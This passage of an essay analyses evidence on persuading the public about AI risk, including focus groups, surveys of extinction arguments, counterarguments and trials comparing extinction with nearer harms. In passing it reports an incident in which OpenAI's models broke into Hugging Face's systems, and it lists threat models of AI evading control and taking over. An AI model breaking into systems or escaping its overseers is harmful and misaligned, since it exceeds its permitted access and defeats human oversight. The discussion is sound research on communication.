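4. Government measures, such as federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new passage had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the later dangers as implausible.

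That may well be right, but the sessions can't show it, because Engagious changed several things at once. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the script more convincing. The news had changed too. Jasmine Sun, who was reporting on data centres at the time, recalls in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that by mid-August people had begun to notice the Hugging Face incident, though it wasn't yet a huge story. Most participants hadn't heard of it, so it probably mattered less than the changes to the script.

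Luck is harder to rule out, because Engagious publishes neither the number of participants nor the dial scores. If each session had ten people, there were 20 conservatives in each round. The difference between the shares of conservatives who found the two scripts convincing would then have a standard error of up to 16 points, and even a 30-point improvement could be due to who happened to turn up. People in a focus group also influence one another. If one confident man says early on that the story terrifies him, several others may agree, and the session then provides closer to one independent opinion than ten.

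The sessions provide even less evidence about the order of the script, which Engagious presents as its most important finding. Engagious describes no version that opened with catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether starting with jobs and data centres helped, made no difference or wasted the audience's attention.

An online experiment could separate the effects of the two most interesting changes. It would need four versions of the script, with either the executives' warnings or the Hugging Face story, and with or without the line about science fiction. A control group would watch something unrelated. Each version of a passage would appear in the scripts shown to half the respondents outside the control group, so both comparisons could use all of those respondents.

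The science fiction line deserves such a test because experts disagree about it. After hearing the August script, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the line gave them a familiar reference point. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about social issues, advises against such comparisons. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, published in The Contrarian, a member of the institute's team complains that policymakers talked about the Hugging Face agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*. The institute thinks such talk makes AI seem unstoppable and draws attention away from the companies that build it. Both could be right, because a film comparison might make people more likely to believe in the danger but less likely to believe that laws can reduce it. Asking about each belief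 separately could distinguish these effects, which a dial can't do.

The dial tests were more useful for finding out why particular lines failed. The line about AI making people dumber did badly because participants who used AI did not think it had that effect on them, although they did worry about children. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but disliked the phrase "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" One good focus group is enough to suggest that a campaign planning to talk about more regulation in general should name a specific rule instead.

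In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of the general public, a campaign for those measures may not need to convince anyone about catastrophe. Support for the measures would also be a poor outcome for testing the catastrophe passage, because support was high without the passage.

### Whether people can judge what persuades

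The case for ratings rests on a correlation between how persuasive people judge a message to be and how far their attitudes, intentions or behaviour match what it recommends. In 2007 James Dillard and two co-authors reviewed 40 results and found that this correlation averaged 0.41. A companion article, *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, argued from several datasets that judging a message effective leads people to be persuaded by it, and that campaigns could therefore use these judgements to choose messages in advance.

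However, this correlation compares people, and a campaign has to compare messages. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose two people read a message about jobs and two others read one about extinction. In each pair, one person was already worried about AI and the other wasn't. All four rate their message and then their support for a new law, each out of ten.

| | Rating of the message | Support for the law |
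|---|---|---|
| Jobs, worried reader | 8 | 7 |
| Jobs, unworried reader | 4 | 3 |
| Extinction, worried reader | 7 | 8 |
| Extinction, unworried reader | 3 | 4 |

Across the four people, ratings and support for the law have a correlation of 0.88. The jobs message has the higher average rating (6 against 5), but the extinction message leaves its readers with more support for the law (6 against 5). A campaign that followed the ratings would choose the less persuasive message. The correlation is high only because people who are worried about AI tend to rate warnings about it highly and also support laws on it. Research on health campaigns has found the same pattern. Non-smokers rate anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers do, and people who have had the HPV vaccine think better of messages that recommend it.

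Campaigns need to know which of two messages is more persuasive. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, tested whether people's judgments predict this, using 151 pairs of messages with data on both judged and actual persuasiveness. The message judged more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of the pairs, which he found was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings by judged and actual persuasiveness was −0.05, or practically zero.

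Even if 58% is the true rate, it improves the choice of message only slightly. If two messages are drawn from a set whose true effects vary as much as those of the 2018 political advertisements (a standard deviation of 1.4 points), the better one is on average 0.8 points more effective than a random pick from the two. Someone who picks correctly 58% of the time does only about 0.13 points better than a random pick.

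O'Keefe's review drew several replies in the same journal. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke cited successful real-world public health campaigns to support using ratings in planning. That second argument is weak because the advertisements that the ratings eliminated never aired, so a campaign's success doesn't show that the chosen ones were better. A fairer defence is that the 58% figure may be too low for AI messages, since much of the research concerns health, where people have heard most of the arguments before, though nobody has yet shown that ratings do better for AI.

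Some health researchers think the problem lies in the question, so they ask whether an advertisement makes the viewer want to quit smoking rather than whether it is convincing. This is closer to the campaign's goal. An AI campaign could similarly ask whether a video makes people want to write to Congress. But this question asks viewers to report the video's effect on themselves, and Graham and Coppock's experiments showed that people often get that wrong.

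In a series of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, messages rated as more persuasive did not reliably have a larger effect on what people intended to do. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that participants first rated many short messages and judged several significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to see one of four messages, the standard message or no message. All four increased people's intention to follow the guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat the standard message across three studies. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to beat it at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later.

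Professional judgement is not a safe substitute for testing messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared predictions with results for 172 written political messages. Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Campaigners who are certain that a message should open with extinction, or with jobs, probably predict about as poorly.

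*Politicizing mask-wearing* is somewhat more encouraging. There, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would promote mask-wearing among Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But with only seven messages, getting one or two right makes a large difference, so I trust the study of 172 messages more. All the groups also overestimated how well the messages would work, so a campaign that bases its budget on expert forecasts will probably expect too much.

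An outcome that is cheap to measure can still identify the better message if the campaign measures it in a randomised test. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared the results of 317 studies on 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign that can't afford the huge samples needed to detect a difference in letters sent can therefore choose between messages by measuring attitudes, with some confidence. But it shouldn't measure people's opinions of the message instead of their attitudes.

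### Where these methods belong

Interviews and focus groups are the right way to find wording that confuses people. If a draft says that AI could "escape its sandbox", the campaign should ask ten people to explain the sentence in their own words. If three of them think of a playground, the campaign needs a different phrase. This requires no control group or statistics, because the campaign only needs to learn whether a misunderstanding exists, not how common it is.

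Focus groups are also good for collecting ideas. Participants' worries about China in the Engagious sessions suggest a version of the script that mentions an international agreement, and the remark about regulators suggests one that includes who would check the inspectors. The campaign can't tell from the sessions whether either version would persuade more people, but it probably wouldn't have thought of testing them without the sessions.

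Ratings and MaxDiff can help to cut a long list, as long as the cut is lenient. It is reasonable to drop a message that nearly everyone picks as the worst, such as the line about the therapist, though even this is more common sense than proven fact. The difference between third and seventh place should not determine which messages are kept. A campaign with eighteen drafts might drop the five or six that people found confusing, unbelievable or offensive, and then choose four of the others that make clearly different arguments. Testing four messages takes about 9,400 people and costs about $24,000, with a baseline question and a control group twice the size of each message group.

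One of those four should be a message that the raters understood but disliked. If it does as well as their favourite, the raters' preferences are a poor guide to which messages work, and the campaign can save money by skipping the rating survey next time.

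## Which arguments for extinction risk persuade people

A campaign that warns about extinction has to explain how AI could cause it, and the available explanations differ a great deal. Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected ten for AI Impacts in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), each with a few counterarguments.

| Argument | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build capable AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. |
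| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate us. |
| Inferiority | AI will make decisions better than people do, so people will hand over most decisions, and control of the future with them. |
| Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. |
| Human non-alignment | AI will give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. |
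| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. |
| Black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, and a powerful system that nobody understands could do enormous unintended damage. |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition can push everyone into behaviour that harms them all, and AI will intensify competition. |
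| Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and large changes tend to bring large risks. |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often see a substantial chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. |

The arguments about agents, a second species and inferiority can all describe the same catastrophe, so if one is more persuasive than another, the difference may be due to wording.

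### The AI Impacts survey

Grace and Young tried the arguments on Americans from Positly, an opt-in panel. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which Grace published at AI Impacts in September 2024, reports four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll" and says she and Young did not check it carefully for errors.

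The researchers also wrote an eleventh text as a control. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Its readers could guess what the researchers hoped for as easily as everyone else, so any extra rise among readers of the real arguments is unlikely to be a demand effect.

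Before reading anything, participants gave a mean probability of 24% and a median of 11%. The real arguments raised the mean by about 1.3 percentage points. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged.

If those percentages apply to all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time, so the survey is only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone. A few people can also change the average considerably. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, roughly the number who read each argument, one such answer lowers the average by about 0.6 percentage points.

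Eight of the ten real arguments raised estimates more than the music text did, but this comparison is inconclusive. If all eleven texts had the same effect, the music text would still rank in the bottom three 27% of the time.

The music text had the third-highest compellingness rating of the eleven texts, all of which averaged between 2 and 3. Grace takes its ranking as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a real argument. A more charitable explanation is that the question didn't specify what the argument was supposed to be compelling evidence for, and people may have found it a good argument about music. Either way, the result is another reason not to choose messages by their ratings.

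### Whether the ranking means anything

The three arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed. Grace describes all three as normal human processes getting out of hand. The three arguments about dangerous new agents (second species, competent non-aligned agents and inferiority) came next. Black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics did worse, and expert opinion did worst.

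With about 45 readers per argument, chance could produce most of this order. Suppose all eleven texts had the same effect, with 20% of readers going up and 15% going down, a net rise of 5 points. Each text's net figure would have a standard error of about 9 points. On average, the highest result would be a net rise of about 19 points and the lowest a net fall of about 9. A campaigner who saw these results would probably conclude that one argument works very well and another backfires.

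One result suggests that the order was not pure luck. Grace and Young thought black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics were among the weakest arguments, and all three finished in the bottom four of the ten. In a random order, this would happen about 3% of the time. But Grace doesn't report that they wrote down their opinions before seeing the results, so the results may have lowered their opinion of these arguments.

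Research on other subjects also suggests that any real differences are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical choice had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that was better on average could easily do worse in the next study. These were mostly choices about how to present a case, and different arguments might vary more. If two arguments about AI differ by the typical 0.10, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 390 people per argument, or about 140 with a good baseline question. That is at least three times as many as read each argument here. The political advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied differed far less.

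The success of the arguments about human processes is plausible. In a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a rogue AI implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss the whole risk. He thinks the basic danger is the power AI will provide and how much easier it will make creating dangerous technologies. This is his opinion about the debate, and he did not test which argument persuades people.

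Even if these arguments raise estimates the most, they may not suit every campaign. The survey asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Someone who accepts the argument about catastrophic tools could conclude that governments should keep AI away from terrorists, but see no reason to stop a careful company from building a more powerful system. A campaign for limits on such companies should check which danger people have in mind after reading its argument.

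Which arguments persuade people most may also have changed since 2024. Arguments about AI agents were largely hypothetical then, but campaigns can now cite the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, "rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

### Why expert opinion came last

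The poor result for expert opinion surprised Grace, because people who warn about AI in public constantly cite experts. A commenter on the AI Impacts post offered a convincing explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of experts' probability of extinction, but more than half of the participants had started with a higher estimate. Someone who had answered 20% and then learned that experts say 5% had good reason to lower her estimate.

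The survey shows that a risk estimate that alarms campaigners can reassure an audience. Even a one-in-ten risk is slightly below the survey's median answer. Axios compares that risk to boarding a plane whose maker expects a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If the comparison works, it is probably because people know how safe a plane should be. The survey doesn't show that people ignore experts, and it may even show the opposite if respondents moved towards the number they were given. A test of expert opinion should therefore compare a text that includes a number with one that doesn't, and measure an outcome other than the probability of extinction.

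### What happens when people see counterarguments

In the first poll, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young came to suspect that the counterarguments, which appeared below each argument, were responsible. On the AI Impacts list, for example, the counterargument to the argument about competent agents is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which few people consider an existential risk.

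Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Among people who changed their estimates, 25% of those who saw counterarguments raised them, compared with 57% of those who did not, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

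This is the strongest result in the survey, but respondents were not randomly assigned to the polls, and different people took them at different times. In the poll with counterarguments, 70% changed their answers, compared with 35% in the main poll. The counterarguments may have unsettled people, but the polls may also have differed in some other way.

People may be responding reasonably when a few counterarguments reverse the result, though the commenter found this embarrassing for humanity. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* knows roughly why AI might be dangerous, but may never have heard a reason to doubt it. If so, she learns more from the counterarguments than from the argument, and can reasonably lower her estimate of the risk.

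*Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a 1999 review in which Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that mentioned no objections. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive than messages that mentioned none. The first AI Impacts poll put counterarguments last on the page and left them unanswered. The commenter suggested following each one with a reply. O'Keefe's results support this suggestion, but they are averages over many topics and may not hold for AI.

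A campaign can't avoid the problem by leaving the objections out, because its audience will hear them anyway from companies, columnists and relatives. A test that shows people only the campaign's side therefore probably overestimates the message's effect once opponents respond. A better test would also show some participants the message followed by the best opposing article the campaign can find, and measure how much of the effect remains.

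### How the answer format changes the result

Participants in the AI Impacts survey gave their probabilities by moving a slider, typing a number in a box or clicking a button for a range. People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace's explanation is that it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place if you don't remember the number. Many of these people may therefore not have changed their minds.

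Such slips raise answers about as often as they lower them, so they have little effect on the average, but they make a count of people who changed their answers almost meaningless. Each button covered a range, which distorted changes just as in the Harvard survey. Because Grace and Young treated each answer as roughly the geometric mean of its range, a move from 4% to 6% counted as a rise of about 9 percentage points.

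The buttons also led people to give substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. Young thought the "<1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low answers seem more acceptable.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that format had a far larger effect. It surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked the same group to fill in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An employee commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wrote that the size of the difference had surprised the team. The examples probably explain some of the difference, since several described very rare events, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the "1 in X" format.

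Random assignment protects a test from part of this problem because the format affects both groups, but the size of the measured effect still depends on the format. Suppose an argument makes people think extinction is 50% more likely than they did before. With percentages, the median rises from 2% to 3%, and the campaign reports a 1-point effect. With the other format, the median rises from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 20 million, which is a negligible change in percentage points. A campaign that uses probabilities to compare arguments should also randomise the format, and trust the ranking only if it is similar in each.

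### Which objections a message has to meet

People who reject warnings about extinction often do so for reasons that the ten arguments don't address. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans in 2023 about the Center for AI Safety's statement, 342 disagreed and explained why. Two researchers sorted the explanations by theme, and one explanation could count towards several themes. The last column below lists suggested replies, which nobody has tested.

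| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | A case for acting on AI that doesn't rank it against other dangers |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | A concrete account of how it could |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A reason why preparations take years |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | A real case of AI getting around its controls |
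| AI has benefits | 8.8% | A proposal that preserves them |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or autonomous enough | 5.0% | An explanation of why harm doesn't require feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | A documented incident |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | An example of damage done entirely online |

Most of the arguments on the AI Impacts list explain how a catastrophe could happen, so they answer the second objection in the table and perhaps the fourth. None explains why someone worried about climate change, which respondents mentioned particularly often, should also give time to AI. The argument from speed comes closest to answering "not yet", since it implies that people may have little time to react later. Many respondents seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation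 reliably. Rethink Priorities suggests arguing that preparations have to start well in advance, which doesn't require claiming that the danger is close.

The order of the objections is less certain than it looks in the table. The respondents who disagreed had a median age of 30, whereas about four in five American adults are 30 or over. Of the younger half, 43.3% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The older half were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%). If the people who disagree have the same mix of ages as adults in general, the two shares are nearly equal, at about 31% for other priorities and 27% for denying extinction. Rethink Priorities found the age differences while exploring the data and recommends confirming them with a larger sample.

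The small percentages may also understate how common each objection is, because people wrote down whatever came to mind. For example, 8.8% mentioned human control, but many others may believe in it too. A closed question about each objection would show how many people hold it.

Some of these objections have probably weakened since 2023. The claim that AI only does what its programmers tell it is harder to defend after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Complacency may last longer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the debate about AI risk, found six who argued that people don't grasp the danger viscerally and are complacent because there has been no past catastrophe.

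Rethink Priorities warned that people's explanations may have been rationalisations, in which case answering their objections may not change their support for a policy. To test this, a researcher can ask people which objections they hold, randomly assign half of them to read a reply, and then measure both belief in the objection and support for the policy. If the reply corrects the belief but support stays the same, the campaign has been answering an objection that wasn't the reason people withheld support.

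### A larger test

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the AI Impacts comparison or published a larger one. Neuroscience News describes a larger set of three experiments, with 10,800 participants, but these compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present harms and benefits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked at safety arguments but surveyed AI experts. The Harvard survey covered a single speaker's case, so it can't show which part of the case changed people's answers.

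A useful test would cost about as much as a modest advertising campaign. It could compare three kinds of argument: what people will do with AI, how AI systems could take control, and what experts believe. Each kind would have three texts, and each text would have three versions: one with no counterargument, one with an unanswered counterargument, and one with a counterargument followed by a reply. The researcher would randomise the kind of argument and the version separately, and another group would read a placebo like the one about music.

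The test needs 1,570 people for each of the three kinds of argument and 1,570 for the placebo group. That is 6,280 people, or about $15,700 at $2.50 each. The 4,710 people who read an argument are also divided evenly among three ways of handling counterarguments, so the test can compare those too, with 1,570 people for each. With a good baseline question, both comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The test would be too small to show whether replying to counterarguments helps one kind of argument more than another, and much too small to rank all nine texts.

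## Extinction compared with nearer harms

An audience may respond better to a message about water or jobs than to even the best argument for extinction risk. People who communicate about AI risk disagree most about whether to lead with extinction. Some think that extinction messages fail to move the public and that messages about nearer harms get people to act. Others think that anyone who fears extinction should say so plainly, partly because people who join for other reasons may not support the policies that would prevent it.

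### The case for nearer harms

Campaigns against nearer harms already attract large numbers of people. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, reports in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post contrasts this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures against a data centre and stopped the project. Marching in London takes much more effort than signing a local petition, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in support, though 96,000 emails is still a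 large number for one city council to receive.

Part of the reason is practical. A data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and residents can put pressure on a particular official at each step. People who want to prevent extinction have no similar process to influence.

Campaigning against nearer harms can also appeal to people who reject the extinction claim. One reader of the post commented that the arguments for extinction risk are wrong, and that a movement concerned only with extinction would help AI companies with their marketing. The same reader said they would join a movement against harms that are already visible.

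Finally, a law against a nearer harm can later be extended. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material Instagram had shown her. His campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The post argues that laws on nearer harms could establish testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that later help prevent a catastrophe, but concedes that this is its least proven claim.

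A weaker argument in the post is that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. Those figures come from the Seismic Foundation's surveys in five countries. Concern might have fallen further without the campaigners' warnings. And in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, although the question was different from the Seismic Foundation's.

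### The case for saying "extinction"

People who favour warning about extinction argue from the policy they want. In its 2024 communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Few people would support a shutdown because of AI's water use. They might be satisfied with data centres that recycle their water, and people worried about jobs might settle for retraining or a tax on automation, but none of these measures would stop a company from building a system it can't control.

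A Dutch campaign described by Truthout shows the difference. In 2021 Meta proposed a large data centre outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people. The council approved it, but local elections then gave a majority to a party that opposed it. The national parliament obstructed the sale of state land, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands has since restricted the largest data centres to two sites. The residents won almost everything they wanted, but Meta's choice of what kind of AI to train elsewhere was unaffected. Enough such victories might still slow AI development by making computing power scarce, whatever the protesters' reasons.

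The institute also argues for candour. According to its strategy, many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. Nate Soares, its president, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see the danger as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

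Candour may also protect trust. A campaign that talks about data centres' water use while its founders worry mainly about extinction could lose trust if a journalist finds out. Researchers could measure any loss by showing everyone the same message about data centres, telling a random half about the founders' main worry, and then asking everyone how much they trust the campaign.

The campaign group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures, a success acknowledged even in the post that argues for emphasising nearer harms. But a message that persuades politicians in private meetings may not persuade the public.

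### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often say that extinction messages do damage even when they persuade, because they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

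The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. If Hoes and Gilardi divided participants evenly among the three kinds of headline, about 3,600 people read each kind across the experiments. On a yes-or-no question, that would give them a good chance of detecting a drop of 3 or 4 percentage points in concern about immediate harms.

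This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the "distraction" claim is simply untrue. But although someone can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction, a parliamentary committee that spends its afternoon on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

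To test whether extinction risk and present harms compete for support, researchers would have to make people choose between them. After reading the headlines, participants could divide a real $1 donation between a group fighting AI discrimination and one working to prevent extinction. If the catastrophe headlines shifted money from the first group to the second, they would have drawn resources away from present harms without making anyone less worried about them.

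The result gives campaigners who want to mention extinction less reason to fear that doing so will make people care less about jobs or bias. Campaigners who prefer to talk about nearer harms can point out that people were more concerned about these to begin with. The experiments did not settle which kind of message gets people to act.

### The trial that put extinction last

Social Change Lab tried to answer that question in March 2026. Its director, Sam Nadel, had outlined the idea in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (2025). He wrote that most people were concerned about AI and supported regulating it, but few took part in any campaign. He proposed experiments with about 1,600 people in eight groups, measuring both intentions and actions such as signing a petition. The eventual randomised, preregistered trial tested 11 arguments, including ones about surveillance,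 job losses and biased algorithms, on 3,467 British adults.

The lab combined its measures of willingness to act into an index. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives four of the scores:

| Argument | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Extinction | 14 |

More than one in four participants signed a real petition for regulating AI before the study ended, which is better evidence than a promise to sign one. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate study in which people said that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, they found the opposite.

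The scores show that the environmental argument was seven times as effective as the extinction argument only if a score of zero means no effect. Neither the post nor Truthout explains how the lab scaled the index or gives the absolute differences between the arguments.

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the best argument to 100 and measured the others against it. If so, the same scores could come from very different results. The two invented examples below use an index based only on the share of people who sign a petition, with a control group at zero and the best argument at 100.

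| | Score | Signed, small differences | Signed, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 27% | 45% |
| Job losses | 58 | 25.5% | 30% |
| Extinction | 14 | 24% | 15% |
| Control group | 0 | 23.5% | 10% |

Leading with the environment instead of extinction gains a campaign 3 signatures per hundred people in the first example and 30 in the second. A campaign that believes extinction is the more important subject might well give up 3 signatures per hundred to lead with it, but not 30.

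If each person in the trial read one argument, each argument had about 300 readers. With a quarter of people signing, the share who signed for each argument would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Even if all 11 arguments worked equally well, the best and worst would differ by about 8 points on average by chance. The total number of signatures can't be used to compare the arguments, because it isn't broken down by which argument the signers read.

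The question about willingness to act may have another problem. If people who read about extinction said whether they would act *on extinction*, while those who read about the environment said whether they would act *on environmental harm*, the index partly measures which cause people already cared about. Random assignment can't remove that difference, because the two groups answered different questions. The comparison is much better if everyone answered the same question about AI regulation.

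Even so, this is the best available evidence on which subjects bring people to act. Like the Seismic Foundation's forced-choice test, it placed extinction last, although the countries and methods differed. Extinction is unlikely to be the most effective opening for the British public, but the difference between extinction and jobs may be small.

The result may also depend on the news. The post reports that more participants wrote angrily about child safety in their open answers during the week when the scandal over sexual images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. The trial took place four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Repeating it could show whether that incident made the extinction argument more effective.

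### Whether anger makes people act

Social Change Lab found that anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The post makes the stronger claim that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This could explain why data centres do so well as a subject, since it is easier to be angry with a company that takes people's water and hides its name from the public than with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

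But the lab did not randomly assign people to be angry. Someone who already hated technology companies would probably report anger and sign the petition whichever argument she read. Anger would then predict action even if making people angry didn't change what they did. The finding also matches what the lab believed beforehand. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had named grievances as the first of five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent test.

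Research on petitions gives mixed support to the earlier claim that anger leads people to act. *Change is an emotional state of mind* (Koenig and McLaughlin, 2018) reports an experiment modelled on the petition website Change.org. Negatively worded petitions made readers both angrier and more anxious, but the findings did not fit the claim. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 real petitions and the social media posts that shared them. Outrage helped petitions spread but did not always bring signatures, so a campaign that counts shares could overestimate how much its angry posts achieve.

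A better test would keep the danger the same and vary how angry readers get. Everyone would read about extinction, and a random half would also read that companies are racing to build systems their own leaders call dangerous. If that passage increased both anger and letters to lawmakers, naming those responsible might be enough to make extinction messages more effective. The result still wouldn't prove that anger caused the extra letters, because the passage also gives people new information.

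### Why extinction might leave people cold

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing in the message that relates to their own lives. All three are plausible, but some have better evidence than others.

The research behind the first explanation has become more doubtful in recent years. According to *terror management theory*, reminders of death make people defend their own culture's view of the world more strongly. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about another unpleasant subject, such as dental pain. In 2010 Brian Burke and two co-authors reviewed 277 such experiments and found a fairly large average effect. But in 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants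 in total, had failed to reproduce a classic result from 1994. In the original study, Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it.

This failure makes the theory a weak basis for advice to campaigners. The failure doesn't show that people are happy to think about death, because the experiment tested a different claim. But avoidance of death doesn't seem to be the main problem, since other messages about mass death have had some success. In the Seismic Foundation's own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story about AI risk was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. And in June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, which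 threatened to kill most of them.

Research on *fear appeals*, messages that use a danger to persuade people to protect themselves, also suggests that frightening people can work. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and six co-authors combined results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the reviewers found no circumstances in which they backfired. The effect was larger when the message described a severe danger people were susceptible to, when it told them they could do something about it, and when it asked for a single action rather than a lasting habit.

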